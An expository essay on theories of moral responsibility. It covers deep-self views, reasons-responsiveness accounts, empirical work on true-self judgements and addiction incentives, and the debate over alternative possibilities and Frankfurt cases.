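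A defender of Watson could say that Huck's belief about stealing, like the husband's recoil from divorce, comes from his upbringing rather than his own judgement. That may be right, but if someone asked Huck in a cool moment how a decent person ought to live, he would probably repeat what he had learned. To credit him with better values, we have to look at what he notices and responds to, which moves Watson's theory closer to Sripada's.

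Weak-willed Mara raises a different problem. Watson acknowledged in a note that distinguishing valuing from desiring does not separate weakness of will from compulsion, since in both cases a person acts on a desire against her values. If people were accountable only for actions that came from their values, Mara would have the same excuse as the unwilling addict. Watson's theory can avoid this result by explaining only what makes an action express the agent's point of view. Accountability would then depend on something further, such as whether the agent was able to resist the desire.

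The coherence and caring theories make it easier to blame Mara but harder to excuse the addict. An ideal narrator could tell an intelligible story about the addict's years of drug use, his memories of relief and his plans for getting the next dose. The addict may even care about the relief, although he cares more about being free of the drug. So none of the theories can distinguish weak people from compelled ones solely by which motive the person acted on and how it fits with their other attitudes.

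### Does the agent need a single inner self?

Writers often call these "deep self" theories, a name that suggests a pure and stable core beneath a person's conflicting urges. Arpaly's example of Lynn shows why such a view can seem objectionable. Lynn discovers that she is a lesbian, wishes she were not, and does not want to act on her desires. A sympathetic teacher would tell her not to suppress her true self. Arpaly says that if Lynn instead read the philosophers who hold these theories, she would conclude that the desires are not truly her own.

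*Demystifying the Deep Self View* answers this objection by distinguishing authority from authenticity. Lynn's desires may be an authentic part of who she is, and she may have every reason to welcome them. A deep self theory need only hold that if she acted on them without valuing, endorsing or caring about what she was doing, the action would lack the authority needed for responsibility. The theory does not require a pure core of agency, and the paper's author doubts that one exists.

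The distinction avoids suggesting that Lynn's desires are foreign to her, but it less clearly gives the right result about her actions. If she kissed a woman because she badly wanted to, while disapproving of it, she would not obviously be less responsible for the kiss than weak-willed Mara is for keeping the money. To treat the kiss like a compulsive act, we would need evidence that Lynn could not help it.

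People's own reports cannot settle such cases either. Mara might sincerely say that her choice came from the pressure to pay rent and not from her, when she only wants to avoid blame. Agnieszka Jaworska distinguishes feeling that a motive is one's own from its actually being one's own. A sincere feeling of alienation from a motive, like Hanagarne's, is evidence that the motive lies outside a person's agency, but the person can be mistaken or deceive herself.

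Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder suggested in 1999 that ownership comes in degrees. On their view, a belief or desire is better integrated the deeper it is and the less it conflicts with the person's other deep attitudes. The better integrated the states that lead to an action, the more responsible the agent is for it. We then don't need to decide which single part of Huck is really Huck. His attachment to Jim is deep, and his action expresses much of who he is, though perhaps not as much as if he had also thought it right.

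Matheson, following Shoemaker, objects that Arpaly and Schroeder's view gives the wrong result when someone is ambivalent. If a woman has a deep desire to give to charity and an equally deep desire to keep her money, each desire opposes the other, so the view implies that she would not be responsible for acting on either. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that she is only less responsible, since they treat responsibility as a matter of degree. Even that is doubtful, because although giving with a divided mind may tell us less about her as a whole, she may deserve more praise than someone who gives without a struggle.

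The idea of degrees is more convincing as an account of how fully an action expresses someone than of how much praise or blame she deserves. It fits the fact that most people have no single set of attitudes that always represents them. But we still have to choose between theories, because we have to say whether the degree depends on endorsement, planning, caring or fit with the rest of the mind.

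### What people take to be the true self

Philosophers test these theories against their judgements about people like Huck and Lynn. Psychologists have found that such judgements depend partly on the moral views of the person making them. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) told participants about people whose behaviour had changed, and asked whether the change came from the person's "true self". Participants were more likely to say it did when the change was for the better than when it was for the worse.

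The two original experiments were small, with 130 and 201 participants. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both with 803 Americans. Each participant read about people changing in four good ways, four bad ways and four neutral ways, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. In one story, someone who used to mistreat ethnic minorities now treated them with respect, or the other way round. Participants could attribute each change to the person's true self, to a "surface self" learned from society or others, or to neither. The researchers described the true self as the deepest, most essential aspect of the person's being.

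On average, they attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. They also rated, on a nine-point scale, how true the changed person was being to himself or herself. Good changes averaged 6.81 and bad ones 5.23. The effects were clear but smaller than in 2014. In the choice between selves, the kind of change explained 20 percent of the variation not explained by other factors in the analysis, down from 39 percent.

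Lee and Feldman's other experiment compared liberals with conservatives, using stories about people who changed in ways that one side would welcome more than the other. Some became religious or patriotic, for example, while others began to support the environment or treat women as equals. The 414 liberals gave the liberal changes an average true-self rating of 6.11 and the conservative changes 4.89. The 218 conservatives gave the conservative changes 6.63 and the liberal ones 5.57. This difference was much larger than the one Newman and colleagues had found.

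The tendency does not seem to come from a generally positive view of people. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues found that Americans with a low opinion of humanity were more likely to predict that a reformed person would relapse. Yet even the most misanthropic gave improvements an average true-self rating of 5.92 out of 9, compared with 4.10 for deteriorations. The researchers also found the pattern among 551 people in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. Most of those outside the United States were university students, so the results may not hold for everyone in those countries.

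In one of their experiments, participants read about an assassin or a robber who made a decision and then acted against it. In one version, the assassin decides to give up killing, but the money tempts him and he kills again. In another, he decides to carry on, but his feeling that killing is wrong leads him to look for peaceful work. Participants agreed more strongly that the assassin who gave in to the money showed weakness of will. Like Huck, the assassin who gives in to his better feelings acts against his considered judgement, but people are reluctant to call this weakness.

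These findings weaken the support that examples can give to a theory. Readers may see Huck's sympathy as the real Huck because they think it is good, rather than because of its place in his mind. Lynn's case is open to the same doubt. When Newman and colleagues described a man who desired other men but believed that homosexuality was wrong, liberals were more likely to locate his true self in the desire, and conservatives in the belief. Frankfurt, Watson and Sripada all hold that what speaks for the man depends on his own attitudes, which were the same whoever read about him.

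But the experiments do not show that the theories are false. Participants were asked about someone's "deepest, most essential" aspect, which is closer to authenticity than to the authority that makes a person responsible. They also attributed more than half of the bad changes to the true self, so they did not treat bad behaviour as foreign to the people who engaged in it. And a theory of responsibility can correct ordinary judgements if there are good reasons to do so.

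We can guard against the bias by changing an example's moral content while keeping its structure. Imagine a boy who sincerely believes he ought to help a runaway slave and plans to do so. When the armed men ask him, he finds he can't lie for someone he has always despised, and he gives the man up. We would blame this boy, and we would hardly accept that his contempt was not his own. If a deep attitude can speak for him against his considered judgement, Huck's attachment to Jim can speak for Huck in the same way.

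## Compulsion and the capacity to respond to reasons

We cannot tell whether a person could have resisted a motive from how well it fits the rest of her mind. Some compatibilists separate compulsion from weakness of will by asking what she would have done if her decisions or reasons had been different. In *Freedom and Necessity*, Ayer applies a simple version of this test to an ordinary thief and a kleptomaniac. The thief would not steal if he resolved not to. The kleptomaniac may also deliberate, but he would steal no matter what he resolved to do.

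A kleptomaniac and an ordinary thief might both want the same watch and steal it from the same shop, but only the thief would have left without it if he had decided to. Ayer thinks the kleptomaniac is unfree because his decisions have no effect on whether he steals, not because his theft has a cause, since the thief's may have one too.

This test misses some compulsions. Suppose a woman is so terrified of lifts that she climbs twelve flights of stairs to a job interview and arrives too late. She took the stairs because she decided to, and if she had decided to take the lift, she might have taken it. But her terror kept her from deciding that. So we must also ask whether she would have decided differently given better reasons to. Philosophers use the term "reasons-responsiveness" for the capacity to recognise reasons and to choose differently when the reasons are different.

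Ayer's kleptomaniac is also an extreme case. According to the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual *DSM-5* (2013), people with kleptomania generally avoid stealing in full view of a police officer. They respond to some reasons, so a theory has to specify how much responsiveness is enough.

What the reasons are about also matters. Compulsive Mara responds to reasons about how to reach the owner's house, such as a closed road, but not to reasons against going there at all, such as her sick child's need for a hospital. Honest Mara would take the child to the hospital and return the wallet the next day.

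### Fischer and Ravizza's theory

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the most influential theory of this kind in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that moral responsibility requires "guidance control". An agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from a mechanism that is her own and moderately reasons-responsive (Todd and Tognazzini, *A Problem for Guidance Control*, 2008).

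A mechanism here is the way an action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation, habit or an irresistible urge. Fischer and Ravizza assess the mechanism rather than the whole person because of Frankfurt's examples, in which somebody stands ready to interfere if the agent wavers but never has to. The agent could not act differently, yet the deliberation that moves her may be working properly. We test a mechanism by imagining it operating in the same way while the person's reasons change.

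Responsiveness has two parts. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to turn them into choices and actions. Fischer and Ravizza use these to define three standards, each of which holds the actual mechanism fixed:

- Under strong responsiveness, whenever the agent had sufficient reason to do otherwise, she would recognise it, choose accordingly and act on her choice.
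- Under weak responsiveness, there is at least one possible situation in which she has sufficient reason to do otherwise, recognises it and does otherwise for that reason.
- Under moderate responsiveness, she recognises sufficient reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern, and in at least one possible situation she does otherwise for such a reason.

Suppose Mara, who is weak-willed, finds a wallet with £100 in it and keeps it, although she knows she should return it. The table shows what she would have thought and done if the owner had offered a reward and she had deliberated in the same way.

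| Reward for returning the wallet | Does she see sufficient reason to return it? | Does she return it? |
|---|---|---|
| None (the actual case) | Yes | No |
| £20 | Yes | No |
| £80 | Yes | No |
| £150 | Yes | Yes |
| £500 | Yes | Yes |

Mara is not strongly responsive, because in three of the five cases she sees sufficient reason to return the wallet but keeps it. She is weakly responsive, because in at least one case she returns it. She is also moderately responsive, since she recognises reasons in a sensible pattern, understands the moral reason that applies even without a reward, and acts on a reason at least once. If the mechanism is her own, Fischer and Ravizza's theory implies that she is responsible for keeping the wallet.

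Requiring strong responsiveness would excuse everyone who knowingly does wrong, but weak responsiveness is too little to require. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who would refrain from stealing only if an angsty teenager were reading the novel *Ham on Rye* in the café next door. He is weakly responsive, but this hardly shows that he controls his stealing. Similarly, if Mara saw that £150 was a sufficient reason to return the wallet but could not see that £500 was, we would doubt that she understood either offer. Fischer and Ravizza suggest that we imagine asking the agent about many possible situations and checking whether her answers make sense together, given her preferences and beliefs. The pattern of her answers must also have some minimal basis in reality.

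They require much less reactivity than receptivity because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. On this view, Mara's response to £150 shows that she could also have returned the wallet simply because it was not hers.

Fischer and Ravizza have a reason to want this result. If determinism is true, Mara keeps the wallet in every exact replay of her actual situation, so they can show that she is reactive only by pointing to her response to other reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael McKenna finds it ironic to establish her responsibility this way when we blame her for ignoring the reason she actually had. The irony would be harmless if being able to react to one reason meant being able to react to any other, but someone who can react to a strong reason may be unable to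 react to a weaker one.

### Taking responsibility for the mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own, which it becomes when she takes responsibility for it. *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (Fischer 2006) gives three conditions for taking responsibility. The agent must see that her choices have effects in the world. She must accept that she is a fair target of what P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and indignation, for what she does. And she must base this view of herself appropriately on the evidence. Children normally come to see themselves this way as other people praise and scold them. If someone's tampering gave a person a new way of deciding overnight, she would not have gone through this process with it.

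Andrew Eshleman objected that a person could escape responsibility just by failing to see himself as responsible. But we often blame people partly for that failure. A man who wrecks his family's finances seems more at fault if he sincerely thinks of himself as a victim of events.

Mele raised a related problem with the example of Phil, a philosopher who becomes convinced that nobody is morally responsible for anything. Phil still deliberates as well as before and cares about other people's welfare. But he no longer believes that he is a fair target of resentment, so he fails the second condition. Fischer and Ravizza's theory therefore implies that he would not be responsible for cheating a colleague.

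Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, defended this result by comparing Phil to an addict who takes a drug because he knows resistance is futile, and to a sailor who knows his rudder is broken. They called the addict and the sailor passive and thought both lack a kind of "self-engagement". They granted that Phil differs from them in some respects, but thought he lacks self-engagement too, because he does not see what he does as an exercise of freedom. The comparison is not very convincing, because the sailor cannot steer, whereas Phil can decide not to cheat and knows that his decision will make a difference. By 2006, Fischer had recognised that Phil might differ from the others in this way and was willing to drop the second condition. Without it, the agent need only understand, on good evidence, that her choices affect the world.

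### The man who would leave home only for a fire

Another of Mele's examples concerns the standard of reactivity. Fred has agoraphobia so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, despite his family's persuasion and incentives, and he misses his daughter's wedding. But he is more afraid of raging fires than of going outside, and if his house had caught fire that day, he would have left and gone to the wedding. Fred understands why he ought to attend, and in one possible situation he would go out for a sufficient reason, so he seems to be moderately responsive. Mele doubts that Fred is responsible for staying at home, because he is not responsible for his phobia and it takes something as frightening as a fire to overcome it.

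Fischer and Ravizza reply that Fred's urge to stay inside is strong but not irresistible. They call him responsible to mark an important difference between him and someone whose urge is irresistible or whose brain someone else is controlling. But being responsible for an act, in their sense, only makes a person a candidate for praise or blame, and they would not be inclined to blame Fred. They suggest that a theory of blame could take into account how drastic an incentive he would need to go outside.

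This reply gives a humane answer about Fred, but it means the theory explains less. Most people want to know whether his daughter may fairly resent his absence. If that depends on how hard it was for him to leave the house, we learn very little from the fact that he would flee a fire. Fischer later said he was open to a stricter standard of reactivity, with "spheres of responsiveness". Responding only in an outer sphere, where the incentives are extreme, would not be enough for responsibility. He admitted that the boundaries might be hard to draw.

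Another option is to give up the single threshold. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, point out that we ordinarily hold people more or less responsible, and extend Fischer and Ravizza's account to cover degrees. On such a view, Fred could be slightly responsible for missing the wedding, while a man who stayed at home because he disliked weddings could be fully responsible. This fits most phobias, which make certain things harder to do but not always impossible.

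### Mechanisms and agents

Tests of responsiveness hold the mechanism fixed, so their results depend on what counts as the same mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza discuss Brown, a man addicted to a very pleasurable drug called Plezu, who would refrain from taking it only if an especially strong reason gave him considerably more energy or focus. They conclude that a different mechanism would then be operating, so his response would not show that his usual mechanism can react to reasons. McKenna objects that nothing justifies this description, and that we could equally well say Brown has one mechanism, which reacts only to strong reasons. In that case, a mechanism's ability to react to some reasons would not show that it can react to all of them.

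The example also makes their treatment of Fred look arbitrary. A raging fire would presumably give him more energy and focus too, yet they take his escape as evidence that his ordinary mechanism could have responded to the wedding. If they treated him like Brown, they could excuse him completely, as Mele wanted. Without a rule for telling mechanisms apart, we may decide first whether someone is responsible and then describe the mechanism to fit that decision.

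Ishtiyaque Haji offers such a rule. He holds fixed the agent's scheme of values, the desire that leads to the action, and whatever gives that desire its strength. A severe addict's desire for the drug, at its usual strength, might yield only to something like the fear of immediate death. Haji's account implies that such an addict is not responsive enough to reasons to be acting freely. The rule makes the test more definite, but applying it requires us to know a good deal about where a desire gets its strength.

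In *Reasons-Responsiveness, Agents, and Mechanisms* (2013), McKenna proposed treating responsiveness to reasons as a property of the agent rather than of a mechanism. Agents recognise reasons and act on them, and it is odd to say that a part or process of the agent does so. He thinks we can take this view and still accept Frankfurt's verdict on his own examples. This avoids having to count mechanisms, but we still have to choose which facts about the agent to hold fixed. A woman who is calm at noon and in a blind panic at one o'clock is the same agent throughout, and her responsiveness at noon does not show that she could respond to reasons an hour later.

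Carolina Sartorio questions why it should matter how an agent would have responded in other circumstances. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) discusses her example of two men who each shoot an enemy out of revenge. Frank would have held his fire if he had learned that his enemy had five children to support. Insensitive Frank would have fired anyway. Neither man learns any such thing, and both seem to act from the same sorts of motives, so it is puzzling how a difference in what they would have done could make only Frank responsible.

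Sartorio answers that absences can be causes. Frank shoots partly because there are no dependent children, but their absence plays no part in what Insensitive Frank does. The 2022 article objects that this lets in too many causes, since the absence of brutal intruders would then be a cause of a person's quiet weekend at home. It proposes instead that responsiveness helps to explain an action by giving us information about its causal history. This seems to be enough, because when we learn that the ordinary thief would have stopped if he had resolved to, we learn that his actual theft depended on his decision.

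### Must the agent be able to see the right reasons?

Many people would blame Insensitive Frank at least as much as Frank. He would have ignored the children, which looks like further evidence of how callous he is. But blaming him is less clearly fair if he is unable to see why the children matter, rather than merely unwilling to care.

Todd and Tognazzini examine this question by imagining Tony, who slaps someone to amuse a friend. Tony recognises other people's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot do so for the person he slaps. He responds sensibly enough to everyone else to count as moderately responsive. Yet Todd and Tognazzini think it would be unfair to blame him, because he could not have recognised the reason he actually had. If Fischer and Ravizza answered that his pattern of recognition is too strange to qualify, they would also have to excuse him for slapping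 people whose pain he does recognise as a reason. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that responsibility requires at least the ability to recognise the sufficient reason that is actually present.

Susan Wolf had described a more lifelike case in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987). JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. His father gives him a special education and lets him watch the daily business of government. JoJo loves and admires his father and grows up to rule as he did, sending people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this. When he reflects on his life, he approves of it and would not want to be any other sort of person.

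JoJo meets Frankfurt's and Watson's conditions, because he acts on desires he endorses and on values he sincerely holds. He also responds to many kinds of reasons. He would call off an execution if it threatened his hold on power, and he may keep his promises to his friends. But Wolf doubts that he is responsible for his cruelty, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that it is wrong. She adds a condition she calls sanity, which includes the ability to recognise and appreciate right and wrong.

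The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Wolf's view has the unusual consequence that blame requires the ability to do otherwise but praise does not. Suppose a woman sees so clearly that she ought to help a drowning child that she is psychologically unable to do anything else. Wolf thinks she still deserves praise, because an ability to act against good reasons would not make her freer. But someone who is psychologically unable to act on the right reasons does not deserve blame, since we cannot reasonably expect him to act on them.

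Philosophers such as T. M. Scanlon and Matthew Talbert reply that JoJo's acts show ill will whether or not he can see that they are wrong. He knows that his prisoners suffer and want to live, and he treats this as unimportant. A prisoner who resents him is responding to an attitude he really has, whereas resenting a falling rock or a man having a seizure would be a mistake. Talbert thinks blame can be a form of protest, in which case it can be fair even if it does not persuade JoJo.

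Wolf can accept that JoJo's cruelty reveals what he is like and still deny that he is accountable for it. Demanding that someone act on a reason seems to presuppose that he can. JoJo, as she describes him, could no more appreciate his prisoners' claims than a colour-blind man could sort ripe tomatoes from green ones by colour. Her opponents think the two cases differ in an important way, because the colour-blind man's mistake, unlike JoJo's cruelty, expresses no disregard for anyone.

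The reply to Wolf succeeds in showing that JoJo's actions are attributable to him and that resenting him makes sense. It is less successful in showing that he deserves to suffer for what he did, beyond what is necessary to stop him. The example also stipulates that JoJo cannot see the reasons against what he does, which would be very difficult to know about a real person. Most tyrants hear their victims plead and have to think of justifications, which suggests that they can at least partly see the reasons they ignore. An inability like JoJo's would excuse a ruler, but a ruler who has merely never tried to see things from his victims' side does not have that inability.

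### Paying people not to take drugs

Addiction is the best test case for these ideas because researchers have given addicted people new reasons to abstain and measured how they respond. In a treatment called contingency management, patients regularly provide urine samples and receive vouchers or small prizes when the samples test negative for the drug. The vouchers often rise in value with each consecutive negative sample and return to their starting value after a relapse.

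Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994) ran an early trial with 40 people dependent on cocaine. All of them had counselling, but half could also earn vouchers worth up to about $1,000 over 12 weeks. The voucher group stayed off cocaine for an average of 11.7 weeks in a row during the 24-week treatment, compared with 6 weeks for the others. Of those offered vouchers, 75 percent completed the treatment, compared with 40 percent of the others.

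Hypatia Bolívar and colleagues (2021) reviewed 74 randomised trials of the method among patients taking medication for opioid addiction. By the end of treatment, the incentives had reduced the use of stimulants such as cocaine by 0.70 of a standard deviation and illicit opioids by 0.58. An effect of 0.70 means that the average patient with incentives did better than about three quarters of those without. The benefit shrinks once the payments stop. Meredith Ginley and colleagues (2021) combined 23 trials and found that the odds of abstinence, typically measured about six months later, were 22 percent higher among patients who had received incentives.

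The psychologist Gene Heyman and the philosopher Hanna Pickard take such findings as evidence that addictive desires are not irresistible. If a desire would move a person whatever his reasons, as Frankfurt imagined, a voucher for a few dollars should not change what he does. Addicts also change their behavior for reasons far weaker than a raging fire. Pickard adds that people often have reasons to continue using drugs, such as relief from misery, so their drug use can be explained without compulsion.

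There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The figures are averages, and in every trial some patients go on using the drug despite the payments, so the results do not show that every patient could have stopped. The patients had also sought treatment, and many already wanted to abstain. The vouchers may work mainly by giving people a reason to keep away from dealers and from friends who use. Avoiding the drug in this way does not show that a person could resist it if it were in front of them.

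A defender of Fischer and Ravizza can reply that their account lets us trace responsibility for a later act back to an earlier one, as we do with a drunk driver who can no longer control his car but chose to start drinking. If the addict could have stayed away on Friday afternoon, and knew what would happen if he did not, he may be responsible for what he does that night even if the craving is irresistible by then.

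The trials are harder to reconcile with the claim that a person who can react to one reason to act otherwise can react to any. Many patients who abstain for vouchers had kept using drugs despite much weightier reasons to stop, including their health, jobs and families. Unlike the benefits of stopping in those cases, the vouchers are certain and arrive almost at once. Richard Holton and Kent Berridge argue in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2013) that addictive drugs produce exceptionally strong wanting, which can persist even when the person expects little pleasure and judges it best to stop. They think self-control can still overcome this wanting, but only with difficulty. A small reward this week might therefore help someone abstain when the prospect of better health in ten years does not.

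The evidence suggests that most addicts have impaired control rather than no control. Someone who responds to an immediate payment but not to more important, distant reasons has some capacity to abstain, though abstaining takes him more effort or help than it would take most people. We can hold him responsible to some degree and still blame him much less than someone who takes the same drug on a whim.

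## Could the agent have chosen otherwise?

The voucher trials show that many addicts choose differently when their reasons change, but they don't show whether anyone could choose differently when everything stays the same. Suppose that greedy Mara's situation and internal state together determine that she will keep the wallet. Then no other choice was possible given both. If we blame her, she may object that she could not avoid keeping it.

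Her objection relies on the principle of alternative possibilities, which says that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have acted differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), compatibilists and incompatibilists alike usually took this principle for granted until about 1970. One argument for it relies on the idea that "ought" implies "can". If a woman is to blame for robbing a bank, she ought not to have robbed it, so she must have been able not to. This argument covers only blame, because someone who deserves praise did what she ought to do. It therefore gives no reason to think that honest Mara needed to be able to keep the wallet.

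A compatibilist can reply that greedy Mara could have returned the wallet even if determinism is true, or that she may be to blame even if she could not.

### The conditional answer

Hobart argued that people like her could have chosen otherwise. On his view, a power consists in a law that connects one event with another. Someone has the power to lift a lamp if the lamp will rise when she grasps it and pulls upwards. Similarly, she has the power to decide to return a wallet if she will decide to return it when that is what she wants.

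G. E. Moore had suggested a similar reading in *Ethics* (1912). He observed that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning but could not have run two miles in five, although he did neither. Determinism does not remove this difference. Moore explained it by saying that he would have walked the mile if he had chosen to. Ayer, too, took "I could have acted otherwise" to mean that I would have acted otherwise if I had chosen to.

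On this conditional analysis, greedy Mara could have returned the wallet even in a deterministic universe. Similarly, a match that stays in its box would have lit if someone had struck it, and this is compatible with determinism.

Hobart considered the objection that an agent's actual wish prevents her from choosing anything else. He replied that this misuses the word "could", because we say that people, not their wishes, could have acted otherwise. Although Mara's wish could not have produced a different decision, she could have made one, because she would have done so if she had wanted to.

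Chisholm objected that all this may be true of someone who was unable to want or choose anything else. Keith Lehrer gave the example of a man who is offered a bowl of small red sweets but has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot choose to, just as the woman's terror kept her from deciding to take the lift. The conditional analysis implies that he could have taken a sweet, which seems false.

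We could add that he must also have been able to choose to take one. But if this only means that he would have chosen to if he had wanted to, we have to ask whether he could have wanted to, and we face the same difficulty again. In the introduction to the anthology *Free Will* (1982), Watson reports that Bruce Aune defended the analysis by arguing that the objection depends on ambiguities in "can" and "possible". Even if Aune is right, a compatibilist still has to distinguish the man with the aversion from greedy Mara.

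Some recent compatibilists appeal to general abilities, which people keep when they are not using them. A woman who is silent can still speak, and determinism does not take that ability away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tim, who is stranded in the wilderness, miles from any car. He has the general ability to drive but cannot drive now. If his friend needs a hospital, nobody will blame Tim for not driving there, so a general ability is not enough for blame. Greedy Mara had both the ability and the opportunity, since the owner's house was nearby and nothing blocked her way. To show that she still could not have returned the wallet, an incompatibilist has to appeal to the distant past and the laws of nature.

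### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument is the best-known argument of this kind. *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) sets out the argument's most widely discussed version, which we can apply to Mara. Let P be a complete description of the world at some time before people existed, L a statement of all the laws of nature, and Q the statement that Mara keeps the wallet. Writing N before a statement means that the statement is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true.

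The argument uses two rules. Rule Alpha is that nobody has a choice about a logically necessary truth. Rule Beta is that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about the fact that if p is true then q is true, then nobody has a choice about q.

1. Necessarily, if P and L are both true, then Q is true. (This follows from determinism.)
2. Necessarily, if P is true, then if L is true, Q is true. (This restates step 1.)
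3. N(if P, then if L, then Q). (This follows from step 2 by Rule Alpha.)
4. N(P). (Nobody has a choice about the distant past.)
5. N(if L, then Q). (This follows from steps 3 and 4 by Rule Beta.)
6. N(L). (Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.)
7. N(Q). (This follows from steps 5 and 6 by Rule Beta.)

If the argument works, Mara had no choice about keeping the wallet, and the same reasoning applies to everything that anyone does.

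Compatibilists who think that Mara could have returned the wallet usually deny step 4 or step 6. Those who deny step 4 think that if she had returned it, the past would have been different all along, not that she could have changed the past. David Lewis denied step 6. He thought that nobody can break a law of nature, but that a person may be able to do something even if doing it would mean that some actual law had been false. On his view, Mara may be able to return the wallet even though, if she had, some law would have failed shortly beforehand.

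A defender of the conditional analysis can reject Rule Beta instead. Mara could not have changed the past or the laws by choosing to, but she would have returned the wallet if she had chosen to. So on the conditional reading, she has a choice about the wallet but not about the past or the laws. Watson made this point about a similar principle that van Inwagen used in an earlier version of his argument. He noted that we can treat the conflict as a reason to reject either the principle or the conditional reading, depending on how certain the principle seems.

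Thomas McKay and David Johnson raised another problem for Rule Beta. They imagined a coin that nobody tosses, although somebody could have. Nobody has a choice about its not landing heads, because nobody can make a tossed coin land heads. The same is true of its not landing tails. Van Inwagen's two rules then imply that nobody has a choice about the coin's landing neither heads nor tails. But somebody does have a choice about that, since she could have tossed it.

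Van Inwagen revised the argument in response. Roughly, we now have no choice about something only if it would be true no matter which action we took, of those we are able to take. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because it might have landed heads if someone had tossed it. The past and the laws still seem beyond our choice in this stricter sense, so compatibilists face much the same decision as before.

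Denying step 4 or step 6 conflicts with the ordinary judgement that past events and the laws of nature limit what we can do. But not all ordinary judgements favour van Inwagen. Watson imagines belonging to a nudist club whose members criticise him for staying dressed at dinner. Nobody would take seriously the defence that determinism left him unable to undress, because he is awake and nothing is physically stopping him.

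An incompatibilist can answer that the defence is absurd only because nobody has a deterministic explanation of why he stayed dressed. If we learned that a phobia had caused it, we would accept the excuse. Watson doubts that such cases support incompatibilism, because the excuse may have nothing to do with determinism. This seems right, since a phobia can prevent someone from acting on good reasons to undress, and determinism does not do that to everyone. Still, if determinism is true, Mara could have returned the wallet only in a sense of "could" that lets the past or the laws of nature vary. Compatibilists have to accept this and argue that blame requires no stronger ability.

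### The man who watches and does nothing

Other compatibilists accept that nobody could have done otherwise if determinism is true, but deny that responsibility requires alternatives. Many of them rely on Frankfurt's 1969 paper, which describes circumstances that make a choice unavoidable without contributing to it.

John Locke had described a similar case, in which a man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see and is glad to stay. He cannot leave, but he stays for his own reasons. He could still have decided to leave and tried the door, whereas the agent in Frankfurt's example could not even have decided differently.

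In Fischer's version, a neurosurgeon named Black puts a device in Jones's brain without telling him. If Jones shows an inclination to vote for the Democrat, the device will make him decide to vote for the Republican. Jones thinks it over and decides on his own to vote for the Republican, so the device does nothing. He could not have decided otherwise, yet he seems as responsible as he would have been without the device.

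Defenders of the principle point out that Jones had some alternatives. He could have shown a different inclination, or failed to reach the decision on his own. Fischer calls such possibilities "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to matter. If the device had taken over, Black would have controlled Jones's decision, and it is hard to see how that possibility could make Jones responsible for a decision he reached on his own.

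Kane and David Widerker developed the main objection. The device has to act before Jones decides, so it must respond to some earlier sign of what he will decide, such as an inclination. If the sign Jones shows guarantees that he will vote for the Republican, his decision is determined, and a libertarian will not agree that he is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee this, Jones can still decide to vote for the Democrat after showing it, so he has a real alternative. Either way, a libertarian does not have to admit that Jones is responsible but could not have decided otherwise.

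Mele and David Robb tried to avoid the dilemma by removing the sign. In their example, Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a certain moment unless Jones makes it on his own at that moment. Jones does so, through undetermined deliberation that the process never affects. Critics reply that the process must block every other decision Jones might make. If his brain can produce only one decision, that decision is hard to distinguish from a determined one.

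Pereboom's example still uses a sign, but it is a sign of the decision the agent does not make. Joe is considering whether to claim an illegal tax deduction. He can decide against it only if a moral reason first strikes him with a certain force, and even then he might go ahead. If a reason does strike him with that force, a device will make him decide to cheat. None does, although one could have at any moment, and Joe decides to cheat on his own. Nothing determines his decision in advance, but he cannot decide against cheating without first triggering the device.

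A critic can say that we blame Joe for not paying more attention to morality, which he could have done. Pereboom answers that this alternative would not explain why Joe is to blame. As far as Joe knew, he could have thought hard about morality and still cheated, so he had no reason to see thinking about it as a way of avoiding blame.

Widerker has another objection, which does not depend on signs. If we blame someone, we should be able to say what he ought to have done instead, and Jones could not have done anything else. Frankfurt's defenders can answer that we blame Jones for his decision and his reasons for making it, which would have been the same without Black. This answer is convincing when the reasons are bad. If Jones had decided to poison his neighbour for her money, it would be strange for him to ask her family what else he should have done, when he had never tried to do anything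 else.

Fischer's article *Responsibility and Control* (1982) shows that the examples give compatibilists only part of what they need. An incompatibilist can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility does not require control in the sense of having alternatives. Black's device rules out other decisions but plays no part in the decision Jones makes. If determinism is true, the past and the laws rule out other decisions by producing the actual one. An incompatibilist can say that producing Jones's decision in this way makes him unfree, even though Black does not.

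One compatibilist rejects Frankfurt's strategy altogether. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that his stories should not change the minds of people who begin with the common-sense view that responsibility requires alternatives. An appeal to general abilities can explain why, since Jones keeps his ability to vote for the Democrat as long as the device is idle.

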